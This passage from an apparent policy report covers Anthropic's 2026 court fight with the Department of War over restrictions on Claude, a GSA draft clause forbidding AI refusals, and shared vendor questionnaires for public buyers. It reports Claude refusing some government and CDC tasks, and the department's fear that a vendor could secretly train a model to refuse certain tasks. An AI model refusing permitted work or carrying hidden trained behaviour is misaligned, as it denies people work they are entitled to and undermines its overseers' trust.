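Hegseth had used two laws with separate routes to court, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other law while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company"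 against judicial interference in an active military conflict.

The final rulings also went in opposite directions. On August 27, Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what the law on supply-chain risks allows. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely. On September 25, the Washington court voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation. That ruling lets the department continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defense work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

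On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

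### The case for each side

The Department of War mainly argues that a military cannot depend on a tool that may refuse an order. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current overseas operation. A commander can hardly pause to settle such a question with a supplier. According to the department's negotiator, Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception.

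The department also argued that military decisions belong to elected leaders and the officials they appoint. Congress and the courts can restrain those officials, but voters cannot remove Anthropic's managers.

Anthropic replied that a use can be lawful and still be unsafe. It knew how its models failed and did not think Claude could select targets reliably enough. It also argued that surveillance laws were not written with AI's capabilities in mind. An official might lawfully obtain scattered records about Americans and use a model to assemble them into detailed profiles of millions of people. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer said at the May hearing that the government could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs.

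Lin agreed that the department may choose its vendors. She found the claim of a security threat hard to believe, partly because the negotiator sent his friendly email the day after the designation. The evidence also showed that Anthropic cannot change a model once the department has deployed it. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

The department still feared that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to refuse certain tasks. Testing cannot rule this out, because nobody can test every situation that might arise in a war. But the same is true of every vendor's models, so it is a weak reason to exclude only one vendor. The department answered that it could no longer trust Anthropic in particular.

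The two laws define the risk differently, which may help explain the conflicting results. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that "an adversary" would sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, so it more easily fits a domestic company with strong views.

The judges also disagreed about why the government acted. The Washington majority, whose reasoning is reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), found that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing business, and that the department acted only after the company rejected a term the department considered essential. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and that the department's memo listed the company's statements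 to the press among the reasons for distrust. The refusal clearly ended the negotiations, but it is a much weaker explanation for the ban on unrelated business. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, did not decide the free-speech question because she concluded that the law did not authorize the exclusion.

### What the department's power achieved

Anthropic turned down an agreement worth at most $100 million a year, so the department's ordinary power as a customer was not enough to make it accept. Anthropic feared that the designation and related bans would drive away contractors and other agencies too, cutting its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's annual value. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which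 had no part in the dispute.

Few buyers could make such a threat. A city that dislikes a vendor's terms cannot forbid other customers to deal with that vendor. Lin concluded that the government had used its power as a sovereign rather than as a party to a contract. But the Washington ruling leaves the department much of that power. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might count as a supply-chain risk.

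Anthropic kept the two restrictions even under this threat. But the department had alternatives, and within hours of the break OpenAI announced a deal to supply it. A buyer that wants a safeguard removed only needs agreement from one vendor with a good enough model.

The two restrictions would also have been hard to enforce, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a prohibited use. It would have had to rely on the department's promise, much as the benefits agency relies on a vendor's promise to delete conversations.

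### A standard term against refusals

On March 6, a week after the deadline, GSA published its draft clause for civilian purchases. The draft gave the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also stated that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The law firm Baker Botts saw this as turning the Pentagon's demand into a standard term for every AI vendor.

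The March draft covered the filters, standing instructions and rules on use that a vendor adds around a model, but did not require vendors to retrain the model itself. Suppose the benefits agency's vendor blocks requests to guess which named claimants are committing fraud, because the model guesses badly. Under the draft, the agency could have insisted that the vendor remove the block. If the model had instead learned in training to decline such requests, the vendor would not have had to retrain it.

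Baker Botts noted that removing refusals could conflict with the draft's own demand for truthful answers, since developers often make a model refuse where it is unreliable. An assistant that has to name a suspect will name one even when its answer is unreliable. The draft let the agency and the vendor change the license and the ban on refusals in an individual order, so the agency could have agreed to keep the fraud block if someone on its staff had known to ask.

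The final clause still requires a vendor to give notice when its own changes weaken a safeguard, but it does not stop an agency from asking the vendor to remove one.

Buyers were already getting safeguards removed through ordinary negotiation. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt but cannot intervene, while the commercial version's safeguards sometimes can. Some of these changes are sensible. In 2025, the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

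A contract term that forbids refusals is also easier to enforce than one that requires safe behavior. An official who asks for a list of suspects and gets a refusal sees the breach at once. If the vendor quietly leaves out a filter that should protect claimants' addresses, the agency may not notice until an address leaks. A buyer with equal power to demand either term will therefore tend to remove safeguards more reliably than it adds them.

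### Small buyers acting together

Fifty cities that are each negligible customers, spending $40,000 on an assistant, could together place a $2 million order. Even without buying jointly, they can use a common set of questions, which can save each city from writing its own and save vendors from answering 50 different forms.

The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, publishes the AI FactSheet, a form for vendors to describe a system's purpose, training data, performance, bias and the conditions in which it works poorly. The coalition also offers a standard vendor agreement. The coalition had more than 850 member agencies by 2025, but members don't necessarily use the form, and there seems to be no public count of completed FactSheets.

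Universities have used a similar form for longer. The education technology association EDUCAUSE and two partners introduced the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT) in 2016. It is a long questionnaire on security, privacy and accessibility, and the 2025 version added questions about AI. More than 150 colleges and universities have used it, and many vendors share one completed copy with all of them.

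Vendors write their own answers on both the FactSheet and HECVAT. A FactSheet, like a system card, lets the vendor choose its own performance test, so two vendors' results may not be comparable. HECVAT calculates a score from the vendor's answers, so a vendor that admits to a gap scores lower than one that wrongly denies having it. A university's security staff can ask for supporting documents or an outside audit and adjust the score, but nobody checks the answers centrally before other universities rely on them. There seems to be no study comparing either form's answers with the products, as DeLancey's did for accessibility reports.

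Sharing a form can also spread a mistake. If 100 universities accept a form in which a vendor wrongly states that it deletes data after 30 days, all 100 have a false answer on file. A university that checks the answer could warn the other 99, but only if they have agreed to share what they find.

The library networks that jointly pay for accessibility evaluations share test results as well as vendors' statements. The 50 cities could also pay jointly for AI tests and publish the results beside the vendor's FactSheet. A vendor would find it harder to ignore a failed test that 50 customers can see than a complaint from one small city.

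### Does the change reach other customers?

Schoemaker describes how government practices spread to commercial customers. This seems most likely when all customers use the same copy of a product. When the University of Washington got a vendor to fix faults in its online platform, other libraries on that platform presumably benefited too, since keeping a faulty version for them would have been extra work.

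AI vendors can change the standing instructions, filters and permitted uses for one buyer without changing the model. Anthropic went further and built dedicated models for national security users. Microsoft's GCC High is a separate product for government work. A government's purchasing terms on refusals or data handling may therefore affect only the version it buys.

Improvements to the underlying model are more likely to reach other customers. If several agencies rejected a model because it invented legal citations, its developer might train the next version to invent fewer, and every customer would get that version. There seems to be no documented case of a government contract causing this, and developers have commercial reasons to reduce such errors anyway. The benefits agency's 3 percent limit could also lead the vendor to adjust only this assistant, perhaps by giving it better documents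 on eligibility, which would improve answers only for the agency's callers.

### Terms that a vendor can decline

A company that dislikes a purchasing condition can stop selling to the government and keep its other customers. Baker Botts warned that the March draft might make federal sales uneconomic for AI companies that earn little from them, leaving agencies with smaller and less capable suppliers. A strict condition can therefore lower the quality of what the government buys without making any product safer.

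A law covers every company it applies to, including those that never sell to the government. If someone enforces it, it also keeps careless vendors from undercutting careful ones. Companies can ignore or avoid a law too, as New York City's rules on hiring software show. But an employer that uses covered software cannot avoid the audit those rules require by declining a government contract.

Laws are harder to change than contract terms, whether the change adds a safeguard or removes one. GSA published three versions of its AI clause in about seven months and could withdraw the current one without a vote in Congress. A buyer can also waive a safeguard in its own contract unless the law also requires it. According to Baker Botts, GSA's March draft would not have overridden state laws against discrimination by AI systems, although vendors might have dropped their bias tests to keep their federal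 business.

Under a contract for "all lawful uses", the law is the only limit on what the buyer may do. If Congress prohibited AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans, such a contract would no longer permit it, whichever vendor the buyer chose. Without such a law, any limit depends on whether the vendor insists on one and whether the buyer can find another vendor that does not.
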